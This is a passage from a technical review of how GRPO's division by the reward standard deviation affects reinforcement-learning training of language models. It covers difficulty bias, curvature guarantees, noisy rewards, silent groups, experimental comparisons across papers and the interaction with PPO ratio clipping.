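The division does make the update a statistically biased estimate of $\nabla p$, but whether this does harm depends on the goal of training. A practitioner who cares about average accuracy on the training prompts has a reason to drop the division, while one who wants the policy to start solving problems it almost always fails might prefer the arcsine weights. But these weights are symmetric, so they favour a prompt with a 95% success rate exactly as much as one with a 5% rate, and few practitioners would choose that on purpose.

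The size of the bias in practice depends on how many prompts lie near the extremes. Bay and Yearick estimated it from Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems, each with the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over 64 attempts. They added up the coefficients each method would give the problems, assuming very large groups.

| Success rate of the problems | Share of the total without division | Share with division |
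|---|---|---|
| Below 10% or above 90% | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Between 40% and 60% | 22.8% | 17.5% |

They then simulated training on 6,000 prompts, with groups of eight answers and starting success rates drawn from the same data. The extreme prompts' share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, which is consistent with the limits on small groups.

After 150 simulated steps, the policy trained with division by σ solved the initially hardest quarter of the prompts 99% of the time, compared with 88% without it. This gap overstates the benefit of dividing. Each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not affect another. Also, since σ is never above 0.5, dropping the division at least halves every update, and some of the lag may reflect a lower effective learning rate. AdamW would have cancelled most of that difference, but the simulation applied the gradients directly.

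*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, also warns that dividing by a very small σ can make the gradients unstable. With eight answers and rewards of 0 or 1, σ is either zero or at least 0.33, so this mainly affects larger groups and graded or learned rewards.

### Curvature as a reason to divide

The main argument for dividing by the standard deviation treats it as a choice of step size. A gradient gives the uphill direction only near the current parameters. Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move, and a long step can overshoot where curvature is high. A standard rule for gradient ascent sets the step size to $1/L$, where $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature.

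Ge and colleagues prove that the variance of a prompt's rewards supplies such a limit. With rewards of 0 and 1, and now writing σ² for the true variance $p(1-p)$,

$$\lVert\nabla^2 p\rVert\le 4X^2\sigma^2$$

The left side is the largest curvature of the success rate in any direction, and $X$ is a constant that limits the size of the features by which the model distinguishes answers. The inequality holds only at the current parameters. If it held along the whole step, it would suggest dividing the gradient by σ² instead of σ, but a step can move the parameters to a region where the model succeeds on a hard prompt more often and the curvature is larger. Within a distance of $\sigma/X$, which covers the whole step, Ge and colleagues prove a weaker limit of $\tfrac52X^2\sigma$ on the curvature. A step size proportional to $1/\sigma$ is then safe, and GRPO's division by σ produces such a step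 size.

A policy with one parameter illustrates this. Let $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, an S-shaped curve that is almost flat when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The variance is low there, which guarantees low curvature, so long steps are safe. Without them, progress would be slow because the slope is so small. The limit is loose, however, because high variance does not imply high curvature. The curve's second derivative, $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, is zero at $p=0.5$, where the variance is greatest.

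The theorem compares the progress that each method is guaranteed to make in one step. Averaged over the random choice of one prompt from $n$, the expected gain in a given prompt's success rate is at least

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2}{2nX^2}\ \text{ without the division,}\qquad \frac{\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2}{5nX^2\sigma}\ \text{ with it}$$

Dividing by σ gives a better guarantee when σ is below 0.4, which means the policy solves the prompt less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. Between those rates, the guarantee is slightly worse. GRPO has the better average guarantee over a whole run if σ, averaged over prompts and steps, stays below 0.4. Ge and colleagues measured averages of about 0.11 on easy problems and 0.18 on hard ones when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths. The condition already held in the first 100 steps, when all the methods performed alike, so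 meeting it isn't enough to produce a visible gain. They add that the σ values of the prompts still providing a signal must also differ from one another.

Both guarantees are lower limits on progress, so a better guarantee does not prove faster training. Success in the theorem is also measured by how small the gradient becomes, but the gradient is small both for prompts the policy has mastered and for prompts it almost never solves.

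The proof rests on several assumptions, which real training meets to different degrees.

| Assumption | Real training |
|---|---|
| Log-linear policy: each answer has fixed features, and training changes only how much they count | A language model's features change as it trains |
| Exact gradients and exact values of σ | GRPO estimates both from a few answers, eight in these experiments |
| One correct answer per prompt | Many differently worded solutions can be correct |
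| Orthogonal prompts: a step on one prompt leaves all the others unchanged | Approximately true early in training, less so later |

The experiments also used AdamW, while the theorem assumes plain gradient ascent. Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these differences and don't expect the constants in their theorems to carry over. They tested whether prompts interfere and whether curvature rises with variance.

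To check for interference, they compared the model's internal representations of 1,000 pairs of questions before training. The average similarity was 0.088, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction, and more than 90% of pairs were below 0.15. The gradients of different prompts were also nearly orthogonal at the start, but they became increasingly aligned or opposed during training, and by the end the assumption no longer held. A second theorem doesn't need this assumption, but it applies to a variant that samples prompts in proportion to σ, not to standard GRPO.

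Instead of curvature, they measured the Fisher information, which takes less compute and sums the squared gradients of the log-probability. It correlated with reward variance at 0.41 when they measured both at the same point in training, but showed no significant correlation when they measured them at different points. This fits the theory only moderately, and Fisher information is related to the curvature in the theorem but not identical to it.

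Interference between prompts also determines how much the difficulty bias matters. If a step on one prompt left the others unchanged, the policy could eventually solve them all, and the weights would affect only the order and speed. When prompts interfere, a higher weight on one can worsen performance on another, so the choice between $p$ and $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ can affect the final policy. The curvature argument is therefore best supported early in training, when the difficulty bias is also least harmful. The accuracy results are mixed too. Dividing by the standard deviation improved accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference in one of the runs at 7 billion.

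### Near-ties and noisy rewards

With learned rewards, σ can be arbitrarily small without being zero. For example, a reward model might give four answers to one prompt scores of 3.01, 3.00, 2.99 and 3.00, and four answers to another prompt scores of 5, 3, 1 and 3. Both groups have a mean of 3, but their standard deviations are 0.0071 and 1.41. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives both groups the same advantages of 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0.

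Without the division, the advantages in the second group would be 200 times larger than those in the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller would prefer the best answer to the worst 50.5% of the time in the first group and 98.2% of the time in the second. GRPO's division gives both groups advantages of the same size, even though the preference in the first group is close to a coin toss.

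The near-tie also weakens GRPO's separate KL penalty, because the penalty's strength relative to the original scores is proportional to σ. The penalty is therefore 200 times weaker on the first prompt than on the second, so the policy can drift far from the reference model while optimising for score differences that may be only error.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, a paper on training language-model agents over several turns, work out how much noise the division lets through. They model the reward as the true value of an answer plus random noise with mean zero and variance $\nu^2$. If $s$ is the gradient of an answer's log-probability, the mean squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate for one prompt is at least

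$$\frac1G\cdot\frac{\nu^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2$$

where σ² is the variance of the observed rewards for that prompt. The smaller σ² is, the higher this floor. It can't grow without limit, however, because σ² includes the noise. The fraction $\nu^2/\sigma^2$ is the share of the variance that comes from noise, so it never exceeds 1.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The answers' true values have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and are all equal on another, so noise makes up 1% of the variance on the first prompt and all of it on the second. With division by the standard deviation, the minimum error is about 100 times larger on the second prompt, where there is nothing to learn, than on the first. Without the division, the minimum error is the same on both prompts, and the real differences on the first are ten times larger than the noise.

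Dividing the rewards for one prompt by a fixed σ scales signal and noise equally, so the relative error of that prompt's gradient does not change. Standardising does harm when the optimiser averages across prompts, because prompts with mostly noise then count as much as those with mostly signal.

The noise model suits games and other tasks involving luck, where the same answer can earn different rewards. It doesn't suit a learned reward model, which normally gives the same answer the same score, so that $\nu$ and the floor are both zero however inaccurate the scores are. These errors can be worse than random noise, because sampling more answers doesn't average them out and the division amplifies them when a group's scores are nearly tied. An automatic check on a maths answer has no random noise either, but with groups of eight it can't produce a near-tie.

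### Silent groups

In a silent group, where all the rewards are equal, σ is zero as well as the centred advantages, and implementations leave the advantages at zero when they divide. For a prompt with success rate $p$, the probability that a group of $G$ answers is silent is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

where the terms are the chances that all the answers are correct and that all are wrong. With eight answers, this is 0.8% at $p=0.5$, 43% at 10% or 90%, and 66% at 5% or 95%. Larger groups are less often silent, unless the policy always succeeds or always fails.

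Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the Big-Math problems:

| Answers per group | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

When they drew groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts, 43% were silent, close to the 44% that the formula gives. They describe 11.2% of the problems as silent at any group size, because the model solved them in all of its 64 attempts or in none. That may be too pessimistic, because a model with a true success rate of 1% on a problem has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so some of these problems would eventually give a mixed group.

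DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a training method from 2025, discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, since they provide no training signal. It generates answers to more prompts than the batch needs and continues until the batch is full of groups with both correct and wrong answers. This requires extra generation, which increases during training as the policy learns to answer more of the prompts correctly every time.

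If fresh prompts replace the discarded ones, the filter does not change the average direction of the update. Silent groups contribute nothing to the policy gradient, so replacing them multiplies its average by the same factor for all prompts. With 44% of groups silent, the factor is about 1.8, and AdamW would cancel a constant factor like this. The filter still reduces noise, because more groups contribute to each update, and it keeps the gradient from shrinking as more groups fall silent.

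Retrying the same prompt until its group contains both correct and incorrect answers changes how heavily prompts are weighted. With $G=8$ and GRPO's division, a prompt the model answers correctly 5% of the time normally has an average coefficient about a quarter as large as that of a prompt it answers correctly 50% of the time. With retries, it is about three-quarters as large. Bay and Yearick's simulation used every prompt at every step, so replacing a group whose answers all received the same reward meant retrying the same prompt. Their version of DAPO improved fastest on the hardest prompts but needed 3.5 times as many samples.

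Even in mixed groups, the advantages are a biased measure of how unusual a correct answer is. If the model answers a prompt correctly 5% of the time, a correct answer's advantage would be 4.36 using the true mean and standard deviation. In mixed groups of eight it averages 2.35, because the measured success rate is at least one in eight. At a 95% success rate, it averages 0.41 instead of 0.23. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses this distortion and proves that dividing by σ rescales it without removing it. The distortion is a problem mainly for methods that use the advantages of individual answers or that retry prompts. Without the division, and with all-correct and all-wrong groups counted as zeros, the expected gradient is still exactly $\nabla p$ multiplied by $(G-1)/G$.

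A group whose answers all get the same reward can still affect training if the loss includes a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, because neither depends on the rewards. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal sets by the variance of their rewards, then measured the gradient from the rewards separately from the gradient from the KL and entropy terms. The gradient from the rewards grew steadily with the variance, while the other was about the same in every set. So on prompts with little variance, the update mostly follows terms that don't depend on whether the answer was good. The researchers link this to a failure in which an agent's reasoning still looks varied but no longer responds to the particular problem.

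Their remedy is to rank the prompts by reward variance at each step and keep the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total, such as 90%. DAPO drops only groups whose rewards are all equal, but this filter also drops near-ties, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives more weight. The filter raised average success with all four training algorithms they tried, but it relies on the variance coming from the answers rather than from chance. When they made the agent's moves increasingly random in a game about crossing a frozen lake, the filter helped with up to half of the moves random, and its advantage disappeared at 80% and above.

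## Experiments that compare the ways of standardising

Several teams have measured how dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO affects accuracy, mostly on maths problems. In nearly all of these trials, every version subtracts the group's mean from each reward. One version then divides by the group's standard deviation, another divides by the whole batch's, and a third does not divide. The most accurate version differs from trial to trial. Many of the gaps in accuracy are small enough to come from the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the prompts and the answers the policy samples.

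### A win at 1.5 billion parameters and a tie at 7 billion

Ge and colleagues provide the best evidence for dividing per prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 500 iterations on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They ran separate experiments on easy and hard problems, and also tested the models on problems from MATH, a set of competition maths questions. The table gives the final accuracy in percent, with standard deviation over three seeds.

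| Division | Easy GSM8K | Hard GSM8K | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per prompt | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
| Batch-wide | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| None | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, but with only three runs per method, some of the differences are not statistically significant. On the hard problems, per-prompt division leads no division by 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.1. A t-test at the usual 5% level requires a lead of about 2.8 standard errors for this number of runs, so this lead falls just short. The 1.8-point lead over batch-wide division falls well short. Per-prompt division's leads on the easy problems and on MATH are significant.

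The learning rate is unlikely to explain the result. Ge and colleagues tried five rates for each method, then reported results for all three at $10^{-5}$, the best rate for the version without division. If anything, this put the other two at a disadvantage. The results were similar when each method used its own best rate.

Batch-wide division gives prompts in the same batch the same relative weights as no division, so its lead of 1 to 2 points must come from noise or from how the size of the updates changes over time. The batch's standard deviation falls as accuracy rises, from 0.50 when 45% of answers are correct (roughly where training on the easy problems began) to 0.20 at 96%. By the end, the division enlarges the advantages about 2.5 times as much as it did at the start. Ge and colleagues point out that AdamW doesn't fully cancel a factor that changes during training.

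They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 256 MATH problems of all difficulty levels, again with three seeds, and measured its accuracy on the same problems. Averaged over the last three evaluations, accuracy was 86.1% without division, 85.9% with per-prompt division and 85.4% with batch-wide division. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 points, so this is a tie. Per-prompt division was 0.2 points behind no division in that average, but 0.8 points ahead at the final evaluation alone.

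Ge and colleagues give three reasons for the tie:

- With eight answers per prompt, dividing can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5.
- AdamW largely absorbs any factor that all prompts share, so only this limited reweighting remains.
- The model could already solve 68% of the problems before training. Few prompts still produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, and those that did had similar success rates.

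Dividing helped the smaller model, even though the limit of 1.5 and AdamW's rescaling applied there too. Ge and colleagues therefore attribute the different outcome to the larger model's high starting accuracy. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their training problems, learning rates and batch sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model saw each problem about 31 times, so its score measures how well it learned those problems rather than how well it would do on new ones.

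Another run at 7 billion parameters used only the harder MATH problems and tested the model on questions from the AMC, a school mathematics competition. After 400 iterations, per-prompt division scored about 2 points higher than batch-wide division and about 6 points higher than no division. This fits the explanation that dividing helps when many problems remain unsolved, but the run had only one seed and a small test set.

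### More ties with automatic checks

*Magistral* compared the same three options and found no significant difference in benchmark scores or in how quickly answers grew longer. Its chosen option, minibatch statistics, covered the full batch in these tests because each batch had only one optimiser step. The paper doesn't give the model's size or the number of seeds for this comparison.

This tie is informative because Mistral's rewards took more than two values. A correctly formatted answer earned 0.1 and a correct solution another 0.9, with a bonus of 0.1 for staying in the user's language and a penalty of up to 0.1 for excessive length. If eight wrong answers all have the right format but one loses 0.01 for running slightly too long, GRPO's division gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer would get in a group with seven correct ones. If such groups had been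 common, the division might have affected the length of the answers, but the team saw no such effect.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the division while training Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 maths problems with rewards of 0 and 1. They generated 256 answers to each test problem and averaged the results over four competition benchmarks. The model's accuracy on a single attempt was 23.4% with the division and 23.5% without it. In both cases, it solved 53.4% of the problems at least once in 128 attempts. Removing the division raised accuracy by 1.6 points on AIME and lowered it by 0.9 on OlympiadBench.

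Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy with one seed, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two, leads of about 3 and 18 of the 1,024 validation questions. Dr. GRPO also changes how the loss treats answer length, so a fairer comparison is with a version that makes only that change. The two-seed averages of all four variants lay between 49.7% and 53.7%, with Dr. GRPO the highest, so dropping the division raised accuracy by at most 4 points. Two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points.

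The learning rate had a much larger effect in the same setting. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% at a rate of $10^{-5}$, but only 45.4% at $3\times10^{-6}$ and 37.2% at $3\times10^{-5}$, with one seed per rate. If one method in a comparison happens to have a better-suited learning rate, the measured gap could easily be larger than the one the division causes.

### Faster learning or a better final model

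A difference after a fixed number of steps can mean that one method learns faster or that it ends up better. Khatri and colleagues separate the two by fitting a curve to performance as a function of the computing power $C$ spent on training:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the performance before training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes $A$ as the ceiling that performance approaches, $B$ as a measure of how efficiently training uses computing power, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ as the computing power needed to achieve half the total gain. Khatri and colleagues conclude that normalisation and several other design choices mainly affect efficiency and barely change the ceiling. This fits their finding that the three ways of dividing performed almost equally well.

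Suppose two methods both start at 20% and have a ceiling of 60%, but one has $B=1$ and the other $B=1.5$. In a short trial that stops at $3C_{\text{mid}}$, they reach 50.0% and 53.5%. At $30C_{\text{mid}}$, they reach 58.7% and 59.8%, so most of the gap has closed.

Ge and colleagues' results on the hard problems look similar. All the methods performed alike for the first 100 iterations. Per-prompt division was about 7 points ahead of no division at iteration 300, but only 2.9 ahead at iteration 500. Part of its lead may therefore reflect faster learning, and a longer run might have reduced that lead further. Hou's run stopped after 80 steps and used half as many prompts per step, so it may have been too short for any difference to appear.

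### A trial that favoured batch-wide division

In *Part I*, Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Ge and colleagues. They trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on maths problems with automatically checked answers, using 1,024 answers per batch and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. In one experiment, they stopped dividing by the standard deviation in batch-wide standardisation. This improved accuracy and stability on easy problems, where most rewards soon became the same, and made little difference on hard ones.

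They attribute the result to the difficulty bias, but that bias comes from dividing by each group's own standard deviation, not the batch's. A more likely explanation is the effect Qi and colleagues observed on problems a model could already solve, where a shrinking standard deviation kept the updates large. The baseline may also have contributed. The text describes subtracting the batch's mean, but the formula for the version without division subtracts the group's mean.

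A second experiment subtracted the group's mean in both versions and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's. The Alibaba team found that the batch's worked clearly better and suggest that it prevents excessive updates by making the gradients smaller. The batch's standard deviation is usually larger because it includes differences between prompts. If half the prompts have seven correct answers out of eight and the other half have one, the standard deviation is 0.33 within each group and 0.5 over the batch, so dividing by the batch's makes the advantages a third smaller. But an Adam-type optimiser would cancel most of a constant reduction like this.

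The published configuration lists one seed, and the shaded bands on the team's smoothed accuracy curves show fluctuations within a run, not differences between seeds. Another finding suggests that the noise could be substantial. Batch-wide standardisation reportedly gave more stable improvement when rewards had a larger scale, but standardising cancels that scale, and the configuration has no KL penalty that could make it matter again. The difference must therefore come from chance or from some other step, such as a limit on the size of rewards.

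### Learned and graded rewards

Dropping the division helped most clearly in training with a learned reward model. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using scores from Athene-RM-8B, a Bradley-Terry reward model. They also tried two graded rewards that multiply the quality score by a measure of how much an answer differs from the others in its group. One measure counts four-word phrases that no other answer contains, and the other uses a trained classifier to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

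The table shows results with the division and then without it. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard give the percentage of comparisons the model won against another model's answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. AlpacaEval corrects for length, and the Arena-Hard figures are for creative writing. The last column counts the different answers the model gave when asked the same question repeatedly.

| Reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Different answers |
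|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × new phrases | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Eight of the nine comparisons favour not dividing. The first row is the most direct counterpart to the maths trials because the reward model is its only source of reward. The uncertainty intervals for its two Arena-Hard scores overlap slightly. These intervals reflect the choice of test questions but not differences between training runs, and Li and colleagues report only one score for each setting. Chance is a less likely explanation because the results go in the same direction in all three rows, although the rows share a base model, a reward model and a judge.

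Li and colleagues attribute the benefit to noise in the learned scores, which the division magnifies when a group's scores are nearly tied. They think the maths rewards avoid this problem because they are free of noise. Another possible explanation is that the 1.5-fold limit on reweighting holds for rewards of 0 and 1 but not for learned scores.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't always do much harm when rewards are noisy. Hou trained with the division while deliberately reversing 10% of the checker's verdicts. Two runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement from the only run with an accurate checker. When all eight answers to a prompt are correct, there is a 57% chance that this noise reverses at least one verdict. If it reverses exactly one, the division gives that correct answer an advantage of −2.65. The noise reduces the expected reward gap between right and wrong answers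 by 20%, and Hou argues that the division cancels this reduction. But the individual rewards are still 0 or 1, so their standard deviation doesn't also shrink by 20%. The small loss is more likely due to Adam's rescaling and to averaging over many groups. Hou did no run without the division, so the experiment can't show whether removing it would have helped.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) also report that subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation worked better in practice. They trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The reward was a weighted sum of several parts, including accuracy, format and how well the stated confidence matched the model's own consistency over repeated samples. They estimated consistency from a limited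 number of samples, so small differences between two answers' rewards may be mostly random error.

### Why the trials disagree

The table lists the main differences between the trials. It names the optimiser where the researchers did, and a dash marks a detail they did not report.

| Trial | Model | Reward | Learning rate | Seeds | Ahead | Larger than seed noise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 or 1 | $10^{-5}$, AdamW | 3 | Per prompt | Mostly |
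| Ge and colleagues, MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 or 1 | $5\times10^{-6}$, AdamW | 3 | None | No |
| Ge and colleagues, AMC | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 or 1 | $5\times10^{-6}$, AdamW | 1 | Per prompt | Unknown |
| *Magistral* | – | Automatic, in several parts | – | – | None | No |
| Liu and colleagues, *Part I* | Qwen3-4B-Base and 8B-Base | Automatic | $10^{-6}$ | 1 | Batch-wide | Unknown |
| Li and colleagues, maths | Qwen3-4B-Base | 0 or 1 | $10^{-6}$ | – | None | Unlikely |
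| Hou | OLMo 2 1B | 0 or 1 | $10^{-5}$, Adam | 2 | No division | No |
| Li and colleagues, chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Learned | $10^{-6}$ | – | No division | Unknown |

The kind of reward explains much of the pattern. Results with learned or graded rewards favour dropping the division, as expected if dividing magnifies meaningless differences. With automatic checks, the division can have less effect, and most trials find no clear difference.

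The mix of problems may explain some of the ties. The Magistral team removed problems that earlier models had solved almost always or never, and discarded groups whose rewards were all equal. If the remaining problems had success rates between 20% and 80%, the standard deviations of their rewards would range only from 0.4 to 0.5, so dividing by them would be close to dividing by a constant. Ge and colleagues saw a benefit at 1.5 billion parameters only after the problems had spread out in difficulty.

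None of this explains why Ge and colleagues found per-prompt division better than batch-wide division while the Alibaba team found the reverse. Both teams compared the same two formulas on maths problems, but they used different models and learning rates, and Ge and colleagues trained only small matrices added to the model, a technique called LoRA. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement, but so could chance. On hard GSM8K problems, per-prompt division led by 1.8 points, and the standard deviation between seeds was about 1.2 points for each method. If those figures are typical, the worse method would score higher in about one in six comparisons that used a single run per method.

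Ge and colleagues used more seeds, which makes their result more reliable for the model they tested, but even three seeds are too few to measure small differences well. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.3 points, an experiment needs about 27 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point at the 5% significance level.

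## How advantage size interacts with ratio clipping

The experiments above varied the size of the advantages and left PPO's ratio clipping in place. Clipping can stop an advantage from contributing to the gradient, but whether it does depends only on the importance ratio and the advantage's sign, so the same limits apply to an advantage of 10 as to an advantage of 0.1.

### The gradient case by case

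For one token with ratio $\rho$ and advantage $A$, PPO's objective simplifies once the sign of $A$ is known. A positive $A$ can move outside the minimum, and a negative $A$ turns the minimum into a maximum:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big)=\begin{cases}A\,\min(\rho,\,1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A>0\\ A\,\max(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A<0\end{cases}$$

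The gradient of $\rho$ is $\rho\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so the token's gradient is $\rho A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ where $\rho$ remains in the expression and zero where clipping has replaced $\rho$ with a constant.

| Advantage | Ratio | Multiplier of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above $1+\varepsilon$ | 0 |
| Positive | $1+\varepsilon$ or less | $\rho A$, at most $(1+\varepsilon)A$ |
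| Negative | Below $1-\varepsilon$ | 0 |
| Negative | $1-\varepsilon$ or more | $\rho A$, with no limit on its size |

The full advantage appears in both nonzero rows. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and the multiplier is $A$, so a token with an advantage of 50 gets a multiplier 50 times that of a token with an advantage of 1. The high-advantage token's ratio can land far outside the band before clipping has any effect. Clipping then sets that token's gradient to zero, which stops it from pushing the ratio further but doesn't reverse the move.

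### Negative advantages with large ratios

The last row of the table shows an unusual case in which the ratio can keep growing without being clipped. Suppose a token in a wrong answer had a probability of 1% when the policy generated it, and updates on other answers have since raised that to 5%. The ratio is 5, so an advantage of −1 gives a multiplier of −5. *KLip-PPO* (2026) describes PPO's rule as a one-sided trust region for this reason.

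The large multiplier is correct on average. The old policy produced this token 1% of the time, and a weight of 5 makes it count as though the current policy had produced it. *BAPO* (2025) writes the gradient this way, with each token weighted by its current probability. But a few rare tokens with very large weights can dominate an update, which makes it noisy.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, argue that this affects GRPO more than PPO, because GRPO gives all the tokens of an answer the same advantage. If two answers share their first eight tokens and differ only in the last, GRPO rewards those eight tokens in one answer and penalises them in the other. A large ratio can then heavily suppress a good step.

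The usual remedy is dual clipping, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2020 for training agents to play a video game. It adds a second limit for negative advantages:

$$\max\Big(\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big),\ d\,A\Big),\qquad A<0,\ d>1$$

With the common choice $d=3$, dual clipping zeroes the gradient of a token with a negative advantage once its ratio exceeds 3. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the same rule, and *DCPO* (2025) caps the ratio at 10 for advantages of either sign. Just below the limit, the multiplier is still $dA$, so the update still depends on the advantage's scale. Dual clipping also stops correcting the tokens whose probability has risen most when it should have fallen.

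Liu and Chen go further and remove the gradient whenever the ratio leaves the band from 0.8 to 1.2, whatever the sign of the advantage. They trained Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 maths problems with verifiable rewards. At 1.7 billion parameters, their method averaged 20.7% accuracy on three competition benchmarks, compared with 17.5% for GRPO. The model solved 55.3% of problems at least once in 64 attempts with their method, 49.7% with GRPO and 53.3% before training. GRPO thus made the model more accurate on a typical attempt but lost some problems it could occasionally solve. The benchmarks contain only 100 problems in total, but the results at 4 billion parameters differed in the same direction.

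### How quickly a token reaches the limit

Suppose training makes several SGD passes over the same answers, and an advantage of 1 moves a token's log-ratio by 0.05 per update. The upper clipping limit of 1.2 corresponds to a log-ratio of 0.182, so the token passes it on the fourth update. GRPO gives a lone correct answer among eight an advantage of 2.65, which moves the log-ratio by 0.13 per update, so the token passes the limit on the second update.

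Clipping compresses differences in advantage when training reuses a batch many times. After eight updates, a token with an advantage of 2.65 has stopped at a log-ratio of 0.265, while one with an advantage of 0.38 has reached 0.15 and is still moving. The first token's advantage is 7 times as large, but its log-ratio has moved only 1.8 times as far.

With AdamW, multiplying all advantages by 10 no longer makes ratios reach the clipping limit sooner, because the optimizer cancels a factor shared by all advantages. Differences in advantage between answers in the same batch still affect how far each ratio moves. In the AdamW runs in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, for example, ratios moved furthest before clipping set in for correct answers in groups with few other correct answers. These answers have the largest advantages.

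Momentum causes the other change. A new gradient enters AdamW's running average with a weight of 10%, so a token's log-ratio changes slowly at first and keeps changing after clipping has removed the token's gradient. The table assumes that the denominator in AdamW's step stays constant, that each gradient from an advantage of 1 eventually moves the log-ratio by 0.05, and that no other answer affects the log-ratio.

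| Advantage | SGD: update that passes 1.2 | SGD: final ratio | AdamW: update that passes 1.2 | AdamW: final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 10th | 1.21 | 18th | 1.41 |
| 1 | 4th | 1.22 | 10th | 1.65 |
| 2.65 | 2nd | 1.30 | 6th | 2.21 |
| 10 | 1st | 1.65 | 3rd | 4.48 |

With an advantage of 1, ten gradients enter AdamW's average before the ratio passes the limit of 1.2. Each eventually adds 0.05 to the log-ratio, bringing it to 0.5, or a ratio of about 1.65. Under AdamW, the limit therefore restrains the ratio much less than it appears to.

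Few language-model recipes take ten updates per batch. After four updates, the token with an advantage of 1 has moved only a quarter of the way to the limit. Many recipes also make a single pass over the batch, so each answer is used in one update, and its ratio by then reflects earlier updates on other answers. This may be why clipping is rare in practice. *Part I* reports a clipping rate of about 0.3% for base models.

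### Updates per batch

Taking more updates per batch makes clipping take effect more often, but also means training on older answers. *Magistral* tested this trade-off with GRPO on maths, using a 3-billion-parameter model and a constant learning rate. With one update per batch, batch size mattered little as long as it was large enough. Splitting a batch of 8,192 answers into more than two minibatches reduced performance. Performance was also worse than with whole batches the size of those minibatches, so having fewer answers per update can't alone explain the drop. The final training used one minibatch per batch.

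Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, found the opposite problem. They used GRPO with verifiable rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. They made only one update per batch, so clipping never took effect. The reward rose at first, then collapsed, and the policy drifted far from its starting point. Adding a small KL penalty did not prevent this.

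The way Mistral generates answers makes the two findings easier to reconcile. Its system sends new weights to the generators mid-answer, so parts of an answer can come from policies several updates old. Ratios can then differ from 1 even when a batch is used for only one update, so clipping can still take effect. Mistral also trained on much larger batches than Zhang and colleagues, and discarded silent groups.

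Zhang and colleagues also tested the ratio's two uses separately. In the multiplier $\rho A$, the ratio corrects for answers having been sampled from an older version of the model, and in the clipping rule it determines whether a token contributes to the update. With two updates per batch, replacing $\rho A$ with $A$ while keeping the clipping had almost no effect on stability. Removing the clipping while keeping $\rho A$ made training unstable.

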